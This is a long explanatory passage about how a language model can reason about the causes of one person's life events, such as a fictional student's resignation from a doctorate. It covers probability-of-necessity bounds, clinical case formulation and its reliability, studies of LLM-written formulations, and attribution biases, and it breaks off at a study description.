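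Because life outcomes are hard to predict, a model should not present them as inevitable. Saying that Maya's perfectionism at school made her resignation inevitable implies that someone could have seen it coming years ahead, but 160 teams with thousands of variables had little success at that kind of prediction. A model should also be wary of stories that seem convincing only because the ending is known. Lundberg and colleagues say that Bella's grades "may have been" low because of her father's death. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up, and interviews with a few families can't show how many. To judge whether the death lowered Bella's grades, we need to know how children like her do with and without such a loss.

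### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity, or PN, can be written as a formula. For Maya, let x mean that a student's supervisor departs and x′ that the supervisor stays. Let y mean that the student leaves before finishing the doctorate and y′ that the student finishes. Then

PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

The subscript x′ marks an imagined case in which the supervisor stayed. The formula gives the chance that the student would have finished in that case, given that in reality both the supervisor and the student left.

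Nobody can observe what would have happened to Maya in the imagined case. But Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that ordinary rates still restrict the answer:

max(0, [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(y′|x′) / P(y|x))

These bounds assume the cause is unconfounded, meaning that students whose supervisors depart would otherwise have left at the same rate as everyone else. The assumption would fail if supervisors tended to leave struggling departments that students were leaving anyway.

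Suppose, with invented rates, that 45% of students leave when their supervisor departs and 30% leave otherwise. The lower bound is (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.45, or 33%. The upper bound is 0.70 / 0.45, which is more than 1, so it is capped at 100%. Knowing only these rates, a model can say there is at least a one-in-three chance that Maya would have finished if her supervisor had stayed.

The range is wide because different mixtures of students produce the same rates. The table shows two extreme possibilities for 100 students whose supervisors depart.

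| What happens to the students | Departures never keep anyone in | Departures keep in as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, but would have finished otherwise | 15 | 45 |
| Leave, and would have left anyway | 30 | 0 |
| Finish, but would have left otherwise | 0 | 30 |
| Finish either way | 55 | 25 |
| Probability of necessity | 15 of 45, or 33% | 45 of 45, or 100% |

In both columns, 45 students leave after their supervisor departs, and 30 would have left if the supervisor had stayed. The second column requires that the departure causes those 30 to stay, perhaps because they get a better supervisor. That is far-fetched, but the rates alone do not rule it out.

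Courts sometimes use the same reasoning to conclude that an exposure probably caused a particular case of a disease. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower bound on PN exceeds 50%. Dawid and Musio warn that a smaller increase doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. In Maya's example, a supervisor's departure multiplies the risk of leaving by only 1.5, but PN could still be well above 50%.

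### Why more population data does not close the gap

Surveying a million students instead of a thousand would make the estimates of 45% and 30% very precise, but the range would still run from 33% to 100%. Each student either loses a supervisor or doesn't, so a survey can't show what the same student would have done in both situations. Without that information, we can't tell which column of the table is closer to the truth.

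Even a perfect experiment may not show what caused one person's outcome. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, imagine a trial showing that a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. Based on the trial, the chance that she is healthy because of the medicine could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

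Combining experimental data with data on people who chose for themselves can sometimes help. Tian and Pearl give a contrived example of a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 who did not receive it. Outside the experiment, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, we would expect 28 deaths among those 2,000 people if nobody had taken it. The people who avoided it already account for all 28, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it. PN is therefore 100%, although the experiment alone gives a lower bound of only 12.5%.

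We rarely have both experimental data and ordinary records for a life event. Nobody runs experiments in which supervisors leave at random, though sudden deaths or illnesses among supervisors might come close. Tian and Pearl show that if the departure is confounded and we have only the ordinary records, PN could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### What would narrow the range

One way to narrow the range is to assume that a supervisor's departure never causes a student to stay. This assumption, called monotonicity, leaves only the first column of the table, so PN is exactly 33%. It is plausible but probably too strict, since some students do better with a new supervisor. If at most 3 students in every 100 stay because their supervisor left, then at least 27 of the 45 who leave would have left anyway, and PN is between 33% and 40%. A model that uses such an assumption should state it, because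 the records of who left cannot confirm it.

Facts about the person can help more. Suppose that half of all students already want to leave before anything happens to their supervisor, and that the rates differ as follows:

| Student's earlier wish | Leave if supervisor departs | Leave otherwise | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to leave | 65% | 55% | 15% to 69% |
| Did not want to leave | 25% | 5% | 80% to 100% |

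The averages are still 45% and 30%, but Maya wrote in June that she wanted to leave, so the first row applies to her. The departure therefore looks much less likely to have been decisive. If she had been content, it would almost certainly have mattered. A single diary entry can change the starting estimate more than data on another million students would.

Evidence about the steps between cause and outcome usually helps less than people expect. In Ann's case, Dawid and colleagues found that confirming every step in a long chain of similar steps raised the lower bound only from 50% to 58%. Evidence that a step did not happen can be much more informative. Suppose a departure could have made Maya resign only by leaving her without a supervisor. If her email shows that a colleague took over without a break, the departure did not cause her resignation. Setting the starting range is a separate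 task from searching the archive for such evidence and updating on it.

Partial knowledge of how the causes are related can also tighten the bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops methods for doing this.

### Choosing and using a base rate

All of these calculations depend on comparing Maya with the right people. Rates for every doctoral student in the country may not apply to a third-year student in a laboratory science. A narrower group would resemble her more closely but contain fewer people, so its rates would be less certain. The rates must also match the question, and those above concern whether students finish at all. To explain why Maya left in March rather than months later, the model would need the share of students who leave within a few months of such an announcement, and the share who leave in a similar period without one.

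Models will seldom have good figures for these rates. If they have to guess, they should check how much the result depends on the guess. For example, if the rate is 45% for all students whose supervisors depart but could be anywhere from 20% to 40% for the others, the lower bound on PN could be as high as 56% or as low as 11%. With that much uncertainty, the model should tell Maya that general rates cannot show whether the departure was decisive, and should not offer her a precise percentage.

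The model should also avoid dividing the outcome among causes as if their shares had to add up to 100%. Suppose Maya would have coped with either her father's illness or her supervisor's departure, but not with both. If either one had not happened, she would have stayed in her doctorate, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 100% for each. Describing her resignation as "60% family and 40% work" would hide that each cause was necessary.

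## Drawing up rival explanations with case formulation

A model can use base rates to estimate how much difference a supervisor's departure usually makes, but not to decide which causes to consider for a particular person. Therapists face this problem with every new client. They usually write a case formulation, which is a hypothesis about how the client's problems arose and what keeps them going. A model can apply the same method to an archive, but it should write at least two formulations. Clinicians who study the same case often infer different causes, so one plausible formulation is weak evidence about what happened.

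### The five Ps

A common scheme sorts the facts of a case under five headings. Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026), in *InsightFlow*, define them roughly as follows:

- *Presenting* problems are the current symptoms or difficulties, such as insomnia.
- *Predisposing* factors are long-term vulnerabilities, such as a family history of anxiety.
- *Precipitating* factors are recent events that set the problems off, such as losing a job.
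- *Perpetuating* factors keep the problems going, such as social isolation.
- *Protective* factors are the person's strengths.

In the study, clinicians worked backwards from the presenting problems to their causes. One client's problems included a risk of homelessness, difficulty concentrating and family conflict. The clinicians traced these to repeated heroin use, and the heroin use to boredom, absent parents and a dealer nearby. They then noted that the dealer's usual route passed the client's home. They added a link only if the transcript supported it, and stopped when they could find no further plausible causes.

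The causes under each heading explain something different. Spencer (2024), in *Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis*, gives the example of someone who hears critical voices. Harsh parents and bullying at school may explain why this person was vulnerable, but they don't explain the timing. The voices may have begun when they did because the person had extra work after a round of redundancies and was then criticised by a manager. The person now plays loud music to drown out the voices and lies awake at night. The resulting tension and lack of sleep may explain why the voices continue, but not how they started.

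Therapists often concentrate on perpetuating factors because they can still change them. Spencer surveyed international experts on how to formulate hallucinations and persecutory delusions, and they agreed that a formulation should be brief and focus on what maintains the problem. When someone asks why they left a job, the event is over, so a model will usually need to give more space to predisposing and precipitating factors.

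Protective factors are easy to miss. Gupta and colleagues left them out because clients rarely mentioned them in a first session. Diaries can omit them too, since many people write less on good days. But without protective factors, a model could not explain why Maya, the fictional doctoral student, stayed for nine months after first writing that she wanted to leave.

### Functional analysis

Functional analysis explains a behaviour by what the person gets from it. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* (Burger, van der Veen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an invented patient who has panic disorder. Her heart starts racing in a cinema. She thinks she is having a heart attack and that no doctor could reach her in time, so she panics and leaves. Her fear subsides, and this relief makes her more likely to leave the next time. Over the following months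 she withdraws from other people and has problems at work. Because she always escapes, she never finds out that the racing heart was harmless, and her belief in the danger grows.

The therapist records the trigger, thoughts, feelings and behaviour, along with the behaviour's immediate benefits and later drawbacks. This analysis can explain why someone keeps doing something that harms them, which a list of past events often cannot.

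Suppose Maya's calendar shows that she missed about half of her lab meetings from October. Perhaps she dreaded the meetings, felt relieved when she skipped one, fell further behind as a result, and dreaded the next one more. A mild reluctance could grow this way without any new event. Or perhaps she skipped meetings to catch an early train to see her father. The behaviour would then have a different function, but the calendar entries would look the same, so a model should not infer avoidance from the absences alone. It needs to know what Maya felt and did just before and just after each missed meeting.

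### Stating every link

Verbal formulations can be vague about how one thing leads to another. Burger and colleagues addressed this by turning their panic example into differential equations, which specify how fast each quantity changes given the current values of the others. In a simplified form, the equation for avoidance might be

dA/dt = aP + bB − cK

A is how much the patient avoids feared situations, P is her panic, B is the benefit she perceives from avoiding them and K is the drawback she perceives. The constants a, b and c set the strength of each influence. To write even this simple equation, a therapist must decide what affects avoidance, in which direction and how strongly.

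The researchers then simulated the patient with and without treatment. They represented exposure therapy, in which a patient faces what she fears, by setting avoidance to zero, an intervention in the sense of Pearl's do(x). Simulated panic rose at first and then faded with treatment, but stayed high without it. The sustained panic was a mistake in the model, since real panic attacks come on quickly and soon pass. The researchers suggested making panic decay faster, or treating the variable as a tendency to panic instead of an actual attack. The verbal formulation also left unclear which of the two it meant, but this was much harder to notice.

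A formulation written as equations can still be wrong. Burger and colleagues adjusted the constants until the simulation behaved as they expected such a patient to, so the resemblance is not independent evidence for their account. With enough adjustable constants, a modeller could make almost any formulation of Maya's case end with a resignation in March. When a simulation doesn't match the facts, the theory, the chosen constants or the data may be wrong.

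For most questions about a life, a model can get much of the benefit by writing each link as a sentence with dates. For example, it might write, "The supervisor's announcement in November led Maya to miss lab meetings within a few weeks." The dates make it clear that this link is inadequate, because she had been missing meetings since October. A reader could miss that problem in an undated diagram. For each link, the model should also cite the timeline entries that support it and state what would have happened without the supposed cause.

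### Two formulations of Maya's case

Rival formulations should explain the same outcome with the same contrast. Here the question is why Maya resigned instead of finishing her doctorate.

The formulations should also start from the same facts. Suppose the archive contains three more details besides the events on Maya's timeline and the missed lab meetings. In her second year, an experiment failed after months of work, and she wrote that her supervisor had talked her into carrying on. From October, her calendar shows trips home most weekends. Throughout the winter, a friend in the lab emailed her offering to help with her experiments.

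| Heading | Disengagement: she had already given up on the doctorate | Overload: she could have finished, but lost too much time and support |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting | She resigns in March of her third year | She resigns in March of her third year |
| Predisposing | She loses interest after the failed experiment, and by June she wants to leave | She depends heavily on one supervisor to get through low points, such as the failed experiment and June |
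| Precipitating | The supervisor's announcement gives her a natural moment to go | Her father's illness takes up her time, then the announcement removes her main support |
| Perpetuating | Skipping meetings brings relief but puts her further behind | Travel and short nights leave her no time to catch up, and worry about falling behind costs her more sleep |
| Protective | Her friend's help keeps her in the lab over the winter | Her friend's help makes up for part of the lost support |

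Both columns fit every item in the archive but give the items different meanings. In the disengagement formulation, the June entry records something close to a decision, while in the overload formulation it records a low point, like the one in her second year, that she might have got through with help.

The two explanations also imply different counterfactuals. If Maya's father had stayed well and her supervisor had stayed in the department, she would probably still have left within a year or so if she had mainly lost interest, but would probably have finished if she was mainly overloaded. This difference makes them rival causal explanations. Two accounts that predict the same result under every imagined change are the same explanation in different words.

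The earlier calculation doesn't show which formulation is right. For a student who already wanted to leave, it put the chance that the supervisor's departure was necessary between 15% and 69%. The disengagement formulation implies a figure near the bottom of that range, and the overload formulation one near the top. Choosing between them requires evidence about Maya herself, and finding and weighing that evidence is a separate step.

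Everything in the two columns may have contributed to her resignation. Perhaps she would have stayed despite her loss of interest if the winter had been easier, and someone who loved the work would have stayed through the same winter. The model should state this as a third formulation with its own counterfactuals. If it merges the columns into a vague list of contributing factors, the explanation will be hard to fault because it rules out almost nothing.

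The scheme also implies that the outcome is bad, because therapists use it for problems and call whatever delays them protective. If leaving was good for Maya, her friend's help may have kept her in the wrong job for longer. The model can avoid judging her decision by saying only that such factors made her resignation less likely.

### How well clinicians agree

When only one answer can be right, low agreement between clinicians limits how accurate they can be on average. If two clinicians each name the main cause in many cases and give the same answer in 40% of them, then at best both are right in those cases and one is right in each of the others, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 70%. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because both clinicians could be making the same mistakes.

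In an early study that Philip Seitz reported in 1966, six psychoanalysts spent three years trying to agree on formulations and succeeded in very few cases. Seitz thought they had drawn overly complex inferences and relied on intuition without checking it.

*How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) reviewed 18 later studies involving 152 clients. Many measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when raters barely agree and 1 when they agree perfectly. The reviewers counted values from 0.1 to 0.4 as slight and those above 0.8 as substantial. Most results ranged from slight to substantial, which is too wide a range for a single figure to describe how reliable formulation is.

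Clinicians generally agreed more about what a client's problems were than about what caused them. In *Interrater reliability of cognitive-behavioral case formulations* (Persons, Mooney and Padesky, 1995), 46 clinicians listened to interviews with two anxious, depressed clients, listed each client's problems and rated how relevant various underlying beliefs were. According to Flinn and colleagues, agreement on individual problems ranged from 67% to 100% for one client and from 13% to 98% for the other. For the underlying beliefs, the reliability of a single clinician's ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.70.

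Persons and Bertagnolli (1999), in *Inter-rater reliability of cognitive-behavioral case formulations of depression*, repeated the exercise with depressed patients. To improve agreement, they specified the situations in which clinicians should look for the beliefs, but this didn't help. The reliability of a single clinician's ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.66.

In *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation*, Kuyken, Fothergill and colleagues (2005) gave 115 practitioners the same case description and compared their formulations with one by Judith Beck, a leading cognitive therapist. The practitioners agreed with each other and with Beck on most descriptive points, but less often on those that required more inference. The researchers rated only 44% of the formulations as at least good enough. More experienced and accredited practitioners did better overall, although Flinn and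 colleagues note that unqualified trainees matched Beck more often on some inferences, such as the client's belief "I'm unlovable".

Even describing a person's problems can be hard. In a 1983 study by Wilson and Evans, 118 therapists read accounts of three fictional children, and their agreement on the main problems was only 30% to 43%. A model working from an archive may have similar trouble, because it must choose what needs explaining before it can explain anything. If Maya asks why her third year went wrong, the answer will depend on whether the model focuses on her resignation, her sleep or her missed meetings.

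Some of the highest reliability figures come from pooling several judges. If one judge's ratings have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Persons and colleagues reported a range of 0.27 to 0.92 for groups of five. Putting their single-judge figures of 0.07 and 0.70 into the formula gives those values. The group figures are higher only because averaging cancelled out some of the clinicians' individual differences, not because the clinicians agreed any better. A client usually sees one therapist, so the single-judge figures are the relevant ones.

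The same caution applies to running a model five times and averaging its answers. The average will be steadier, but the runs share the same training and may share the same errors.

In *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* (Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues, 2019), seven experienced clinicians wrote 425 plain-language formulations of patients in a trial. Raters scored the similarity of pairs of formulations from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that half the content had the same meaning. Pairs about the same patient averaged 4.6, and pairs about different patients averaged 1.9. The formulations therefore contained real information about the patients, but two experts who had heard the same interview agreed on only a little more than half of the content. The high reported reliability of 0.82 measures how well the raters agreed on the similarity scores, not how similar the formulations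 were.

Inferred mechanisms again matched less well (3.9) than predisposing life events (4.8). Clinicians could disagree substantially. One wrote that a patient had "a stable, secure childhood" with an authoritarian and somewhat remote father, while another wrote that the father's authoritarian style seemed to have affected the whole family.

Flinn and colleagues found signs that training and experience improve agreement between clinicians. In one study they reviewed, clinicians had to give evidence for each part of a formulation and reached fair to moderate reliability, perhaps because the requirement kept them from inferring too much. Only one study in the review tested whether clinicians stick to their own formulations. With no new information, they kept 85% to 97% of the items after three months. Clinicians may therefore agree with themselves much more than with each other, which could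 make them more certain of their formulations than they should be.

Later research hasn't produced a clearer answer. Spencer's review expanded the set to 32 studies and found that researchers still measured reliability inconsistently.

### Whether formulation improves treatment

If formulations identified the true causes of people's problems, we might expect treatment based on them to work better than standard treatment. *Tailor-made versus standardized therapy of phobic patients* (Schulte, Künzel, Pepping and colleagues, 1992) compared the two approaches. Schulte later wrote in *Tailor-made and Standardized Therapy* (1996) that research with phobic patients and various other studies had not shown an advantage for treatment based on an individual analysis. Schulte concluded that for at least some disorders, a diagnosis is enough to choose the treatment, though therapists still have to adapt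 the standard method to each patient and encourage the patient to take part. The psychologist G. Terence Wilson went further that same year, arguing that clinical judgement is too fallible to rely on and that treatment from a manual works just as well.

Recent evidence is more mixed. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (Ong, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) cites research that supports personalised treatment, including promising results up to a year later when therapists targeted key symptoms in a patient's own network of problems. But personalising treatment is broader than writing a formulation, so these results don't show that the formulations were correct.

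In a trial of cognitive therapy for people with psychosis who were not taking antipsychotic drugs, Spencer found tentative evidence that treatment worked less well if therapists explored a client's life history too early. Gilboa-Schechtman (2024), in *Case Conceptualization in Clinical Practice and Training*, notes that very little research has tested whether better formulations lead to better outcomes.

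Defenders of formulation reply that a formulation can be useful even if it isn't the one right explanation. The clinical psychologist Gillian Butler, whom Flinn and colleagues cite, calls formulations theory-based guesses and argues that different ones may be equally valuable. Gilboa-Schechtman argues that every model of a client is incomplete, so therapists should judge one by whether it leads to useful ideas for treatment. For example, two therapists might explain a client's low mood differently but both help by encouraging the client to see friends again.

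This is a good defence of formulation in therapy, where the therapist sees the client again and can change course. It is less helpful for someone who wants to know why an event happened. Exposure can cure a phobia whether or not the therapist knows how it began, so a successful treatment doesn't confirm the therapist's account of its origin. Likewise, Schulte's results don't show that the individual analyses were wrong, because the analyses may have been right about causes that didn't affect which treatment worked.

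A model explaining Maya's resignation also gets little of the correction that therapy provides, because she cannot return to the previous September and try again with a different supervisor. If the overload formulation comforts her or helps her plan her next job, that is a benefit, but it is not evidence that overload caused her to leave. The model should keep a formulation's usefulness separate from its accuracy. It may reasonably offer one to help her think about the year ahead while leaving open whether it explains her resignation.

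### Formulations made by language models

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce formulations like those of clinicians. They used transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions, each about 1,800 words long. Two clinicians drew a causal graph for each session, with factors as points and causal links as arrows. The researchers had Llama-3 8B, a small model, list the factors and decide, one pair at a time, whether the first factor caused the second.

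They compared the graphs with a measure called NetSimile, where 1 means identical structure. Different pairs of clinicians worked on each half of the sessions.

| Sessions | The two clinicians | Model and clinician A | Model and clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of 23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Second group of 23 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| All 46 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's graphs fall within the natural variability of human formulations. The overall averages are close, but the model matched the clinicians about as well as they matched each other only where they disagreed most. Where they agreed more, the model's graphs were clearly further from both clinicians' graphs than those were from each other.

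NetSimile also compares the shape of graphs, such as how many arrows each point has, and ignores what the points stand for. A graph showing Maya's father's illness as the cause and one showing a failed experiment as the cause could score 1. The researchers compared meanings separately. The factors in the model's graphs had an average similarity of about 0.75 to those in the clinicians' graphs, compared with 0.81 between clinicians. But texts about anxiety and family conflict tend to resemble each other anyway, and the researchers report no scores for graphs from different sessions. Sørbye and colleagues made that comparison by including mismatched patients, so their results are easier to interpret.

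Experts also rated the model's graphs at about 20 out of 30 on average, but they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict (kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.07, where 0 is chance-level agreement). Ratings this inconsistent could easily miss a real difference in quality, so they cannot show that the model was as good as the clinicians.

Where a clinician drew A → B → C, the model often added A → C, which forms a triangle. Its graphs contained an average of 1.06 triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the clinicians. Experts generally found the extra arrows plausible, but these arrows change the explanation. Suppose Maya slept badly because of her father's illness, and fell behind because she slept badly. With only those two arrows, better sleep would have prevented the illness from putting her behind. If the model adds an arrow straight from the illness to falling behind,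 better sleep would not have been enough.

The procedure made such mistakes likely. If someone asks whether the illness caused Maya to fall behind, "yes" is correct even if the illness did so only by affecting her sleep. The model should instead answer whether the illness would still have put her behind if her sleep had stayed the same.

The graphs also didn't show the order in which factors occurred, and some listed the same factor twice, such as "increased stress" and "stress increasing". Clinicians linked presenting problems most strongly to perpetuating factors, while the model linked them relatively more to recent triggers. Newer and larger models would probably avoid some of these faults. Asking about every pair separately would still encourage too many arrows, because the model would judge each link without considering how much the others already explain.

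Ong and colleagues found a similar excess with larger models. From transcripts of 77 therapy sessions with six clients, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama picked out the clinically relevant remarks and grouped them into themes, such as fear of rejection. Three different models then voted on which themes influenced which. The system identified over 90% of the remarks that human annotators had marked, but it drew so many connections between themes that the resulting networks were dense and confusing, even though the individual connections seemed plausible.

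Therapists compared three versions of each network. They agreed fairly well on which was clearest (kappa 0.61) but hardly at all on which gave the most insight into the client (kappa 0.10). The therapists usually preferred the version in which different models voted to those that used one model with varied prompts or settings. Language models produced all three versions, so the comparison doesn't show how they would fare against a therapist's own formulation. The researchers also checked two clients' networks against their earlier study of the same people, and the main themes matched. They argue that such networks could be reliably useful even if they aren't reliably accurate, and recommend treating them as hypotheses. Whether the networks improve treatment remains untested, as it does for therapists' formulations.

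### Adding research findings to a formulation

Giving a model relevant research can also improve its formulations. *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation* (Yokotani, Jikihara and Koiwa, 2026) tested this with a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as "parent distress is associated with child distress". The facts came from 1,544 abstracts, mostly about parents' mental health and children's disorders. A psychologist wrote 25 fictional cases of stressed parents based on blog posts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then wrote formulations with and without relevant findings from the graph, and a human expert wrote another set. A third psychologist scored them all from 1 to 7 without being told who or what had written them.

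| Quality | Claude alone | Claude with research findings | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5.36 | 5.64 | 6.20 |
| Correctness | 4.56 | 5.96 | 5.12 |
| Completeness | 4.60 | 6.12 | 4.32 |
| Feasibility | 4.76 | 5.48 | 5.12 |

Claude scored higher for correctness, completeness and feasibility when it was given the research findings. It then scored higher than the human expert on correctness and completeness, while the expert scored best on consistency. The expert's formulations were about half as long, partly because the expert deliberately left out material that a stressed parent might struggle to absorb. These omissions probably lowered the expert's completeness score, and the difference in length may have shown the rater which texts a human had written. The study had only one case writer, one expert and one rater, so it cannot show how Claude would compare with therapists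 in general.

Texts could also score well, even for completeness, without explaining much about causes. The rater checked each text for 18 elements that formulations often contain. None of the 125 texts, including 50 from two further versions of the prompt, covered the parent's recent history or childhood, and only four mentioned perpetuating factors. About 70% mentioned the parent's strengths. The texts were closer to supportive letters than to accounts of how the problems arose.

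In one case, a mother had told the authorities that she was exhausted and had thought about killing her disabled son, who was then taken into temporary care. One version of Claude added that research links autism with restricted and repetitive behaviours, which is true of autism in general but does not explain what happened to her. Research can still suggest causes that a model would otherwise overlook and provide base rates. For Maya, a finding that family illness often interrupts doctoral study would be a good reason to include her father's illness in one of the formulations.

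## Which causes people and models tend to favour

The disengagement formulation places the main cause mostly in Maya, the fictional doctoral student, who lost interest in her work. The overload formulation places it mostly in her circumstances, because her father fell ill and her supervisor announced plans to leave. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people favour causes in the person or in the circumstances, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. A model that usually favours one kind of cause could choose a formulation out of habit, before weighing the evidence in the archive.

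### Causes in the person and in the situation

Research on attribution, the assignment of causes to behaviour and outcomes, began with a 1958 book by the psychologist Fritz Heider. Heider wanted to describe the "naive psychology" that people use to explain each other, whether or not its assumptions are true. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology* quotes Heider's comparison with naive physics, in which people allow for simple mechanical laws that they never put into words when they act. Heider's most basic distinction, quoted in Weiner's *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985), is between "factors within the person and factors within the environment".

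Harold Kelley's *The processes of causal attribution* (1973) summarises his theory that people choose between the two by comparing cases. They ask three questions, which a model can also ask about the lab meetings Maya missed from October.

| Kelley's question | Applied to the missed meetings | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: do other people do the same in this situation? | Did the rest of the lab miss meetings too? | Minutes sent by email |
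| Distinctiveness: does the person do this only in this situation? | Did Maya keep her other commitments, such as teaching? | Calendar and emails |
| Consistency: does it happen whenever the situation recurs? | Did she miss most of the meetings or only some? | Calendar |

Suppose Maya had missed nearly every meeting while the rest of the lab attended, and had also missed teaching sessions and seminars. According to Kelley's theory, people would put her absences down to something about her. If instead her colleagues had also stayed away and Maya had kept all her other commitments, people would put the absences down to the meetings. Maya actually missed only about half the meetings, so people would look for circumstances that changed from week to week, such as an early train.

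People can easily draw the wrong conclusion when only Maya is absent and she misses everything. Her father's illness was an outside event, but it could produce this pattern because it affected nobody else in the lab and could have disrupted all her commitments. Losing interest in the doctorate could produce the same pattern. Evidence that a cause is particular to Maya therefore doesn't show that it is one of her traits or wishes. A better comparison would be with students who also had an ill parent, or with Maya herself before September.

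In *The How and What of Why* (1972), McArthur tested Kelley's theory by giving people brief reports of 16 responses by others, with high or low levels of the three kinds of information, and asking what had caused each response. People use consensus information least, according to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*. A personal archive makes this neglect more likely, because it may contain ten years of Maya's behaviour and almost nothing about how other students behaved in the same situation, a gap that base rates partly fill.

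### What each kind of cause implies for the future

Weiner's theory explains why the choice of cause matters to the person. It classifies causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it). The table applies these properties to four invented explanations for the experiment that failed in Maya's second year.

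| Cause | Explanation of the failure | Locus | Stability | Could Maya control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | She has no aptitude for laboratory work | Internal | Stable | No |
| Effort | She rushed the preparation that month | Internal | Unstable | Yes |
| Difficulty | Nobody could have made the method work | External | Stable | No |
| Luck | A freezer broke down and ruined the samples | External | Unstable | No |

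Weiner predicts that people's expectations depend on how stable they think the cause is. Maya will expect to fail again if she blames her aptitude, but has no reason to if she blames the freezer. Control matters less for hope than it may seem. In an example from Weiner (2018), someone turns down a date because they have the flu. Nobody can control the flu, but it will pass, so the person who asked still has hope, which they would not have if the other person had married.

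Whether a cause seems controllable affects other feelings. People who blame a failure on low ability tend to feel shame and withdraw, while those who blame low effort tend to feel guilt and try harder, even though both causes are internal. Weiner cautions that these emotions don't always follow, and that someone may neglect an important task without feeling guilty.

The evidence on expectations is consistent but indirect. Weiner listed a dozen studies in which people were more confident that an outcome would recur if they attributed it to a stable cause. Many used anagrams, puzzles or imaginary cases, and Weiner accepted that none was definitive. Weiner also cited research in which people who had dropped out of school were more likely to intend to return if they thought they had left because they needed a break than if they thought they had left because they could not benefit from school.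 Some of those who expected no benefit may have been right, so this result doesn't show that changing their explanation would have changed their plans.

In Weiner's theory, a person's hopes depend on what they believe caused an outcome, whether or not they are right. A model that wrongly attributes the failed experiment to Maya's aptitude could therefore lower her hopes as much as if it were correct.

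Weiner later identified faults in the original four-way scheme. People can improve an ability by learning, and they often treat effort as a lasting trait, as when they call someone lazy. They may also think of luck as something a person has. If a model writes that Maya "didn't work hard enough", she could read this as a comment on one month or on her character. "You spent six hours in the lab that month" is clearer, and she can check it.

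### Biases in human explanations

People tend to give more internal and lasting causes for good events than for bad ones, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies of this bias. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), according to a student thesis by Coalson. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for good events is more internal than about 83% of the ratings for bad events. A later meta-analysis of 69 studies found a moderate bias that depended on conditions, according to Simply Psychology. The same site reports that self-enhancement is strongest in individualistic cultures and may weaken or reverse in collectivistic ones.

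A difference this large doesn't prove that people are wrong about any particular event. People choose tasks they expect to do well, so their successes may come more from skill and their failures more from bad luck. But the bias is a reason to look for other evidence when Maya writes in her diary that a good result came from her planning and a bad one from the equipment.

Emails may favour causes outside the writer's control even more. Weiner describes research showing that people who miss a social engagement tend to blame something they couldn't control, such as a flat tyre, rather than say they decided to watch television, partly to avoid making the other person angry. If Maya emailed the lab that a late train had made her miss a meeting, the email shows what excuse she gave. Her calendar or location history might show whether the train was the cause.

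In 2006, Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of the actor–observer difference, the proposed tendency for people to explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their traits. The average difference was close to zero, and it fell to zero after corrections for possible publication bias. Psychologists had believed in a general difference for many years after Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed it in 1971. The predicted difference did appear for negative events, as when a student who fails blames an unfair test and an onlooker blames the student's laziness, but it reversed for positive ones. A checker should therefore not assume that outsiders always put too much weight on character. That risk is greater when the question is about a failure, as it often is when people ask why their lives went badly.

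Actors and observers may also disagree about whether a cause will last. In one study Weiner cites, criminals judged the causes of their crimes to be less stable than prison officials did, and were less likely to expect anyone to reoffend. Neither group was neutral, because criminals want release and officials want to avoid releasing someone dangerous.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Participants who were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred rated it as more likely than other participants did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the passage they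 considered relevant. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, less than half the figure for the self-serving bias.

A model explaining Maya's resignation reads her own account of events, but as an observer who knows the outcome. It may repeat any self-serving bias in her explanations if it adopts them, or put too much weight on her character if it discounts them. Because it knows that she resigned in March, it may also read her June entry about wanting to leave as the moment she decided. Many students who go on to finish a doctorate may have written similar entries, and someone reading Maya's in June might have seen only an ordinary bad week.

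### "Talent or Luck?"

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the attribution tests described here, in *Talent or Luck?*. They used GPT-4o to write 400 templates about success and failure in ten areas of life, including education, work and sport, then filled in names and identities to produce about 140,000 prompts. In a typical prompt, Wei, who is Chinese, has won a national mathematics competition. The model chooses between four explanations, which correspond to effort, ability, task difficulty and luck.

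The score uses the probability that the model gives to each option:

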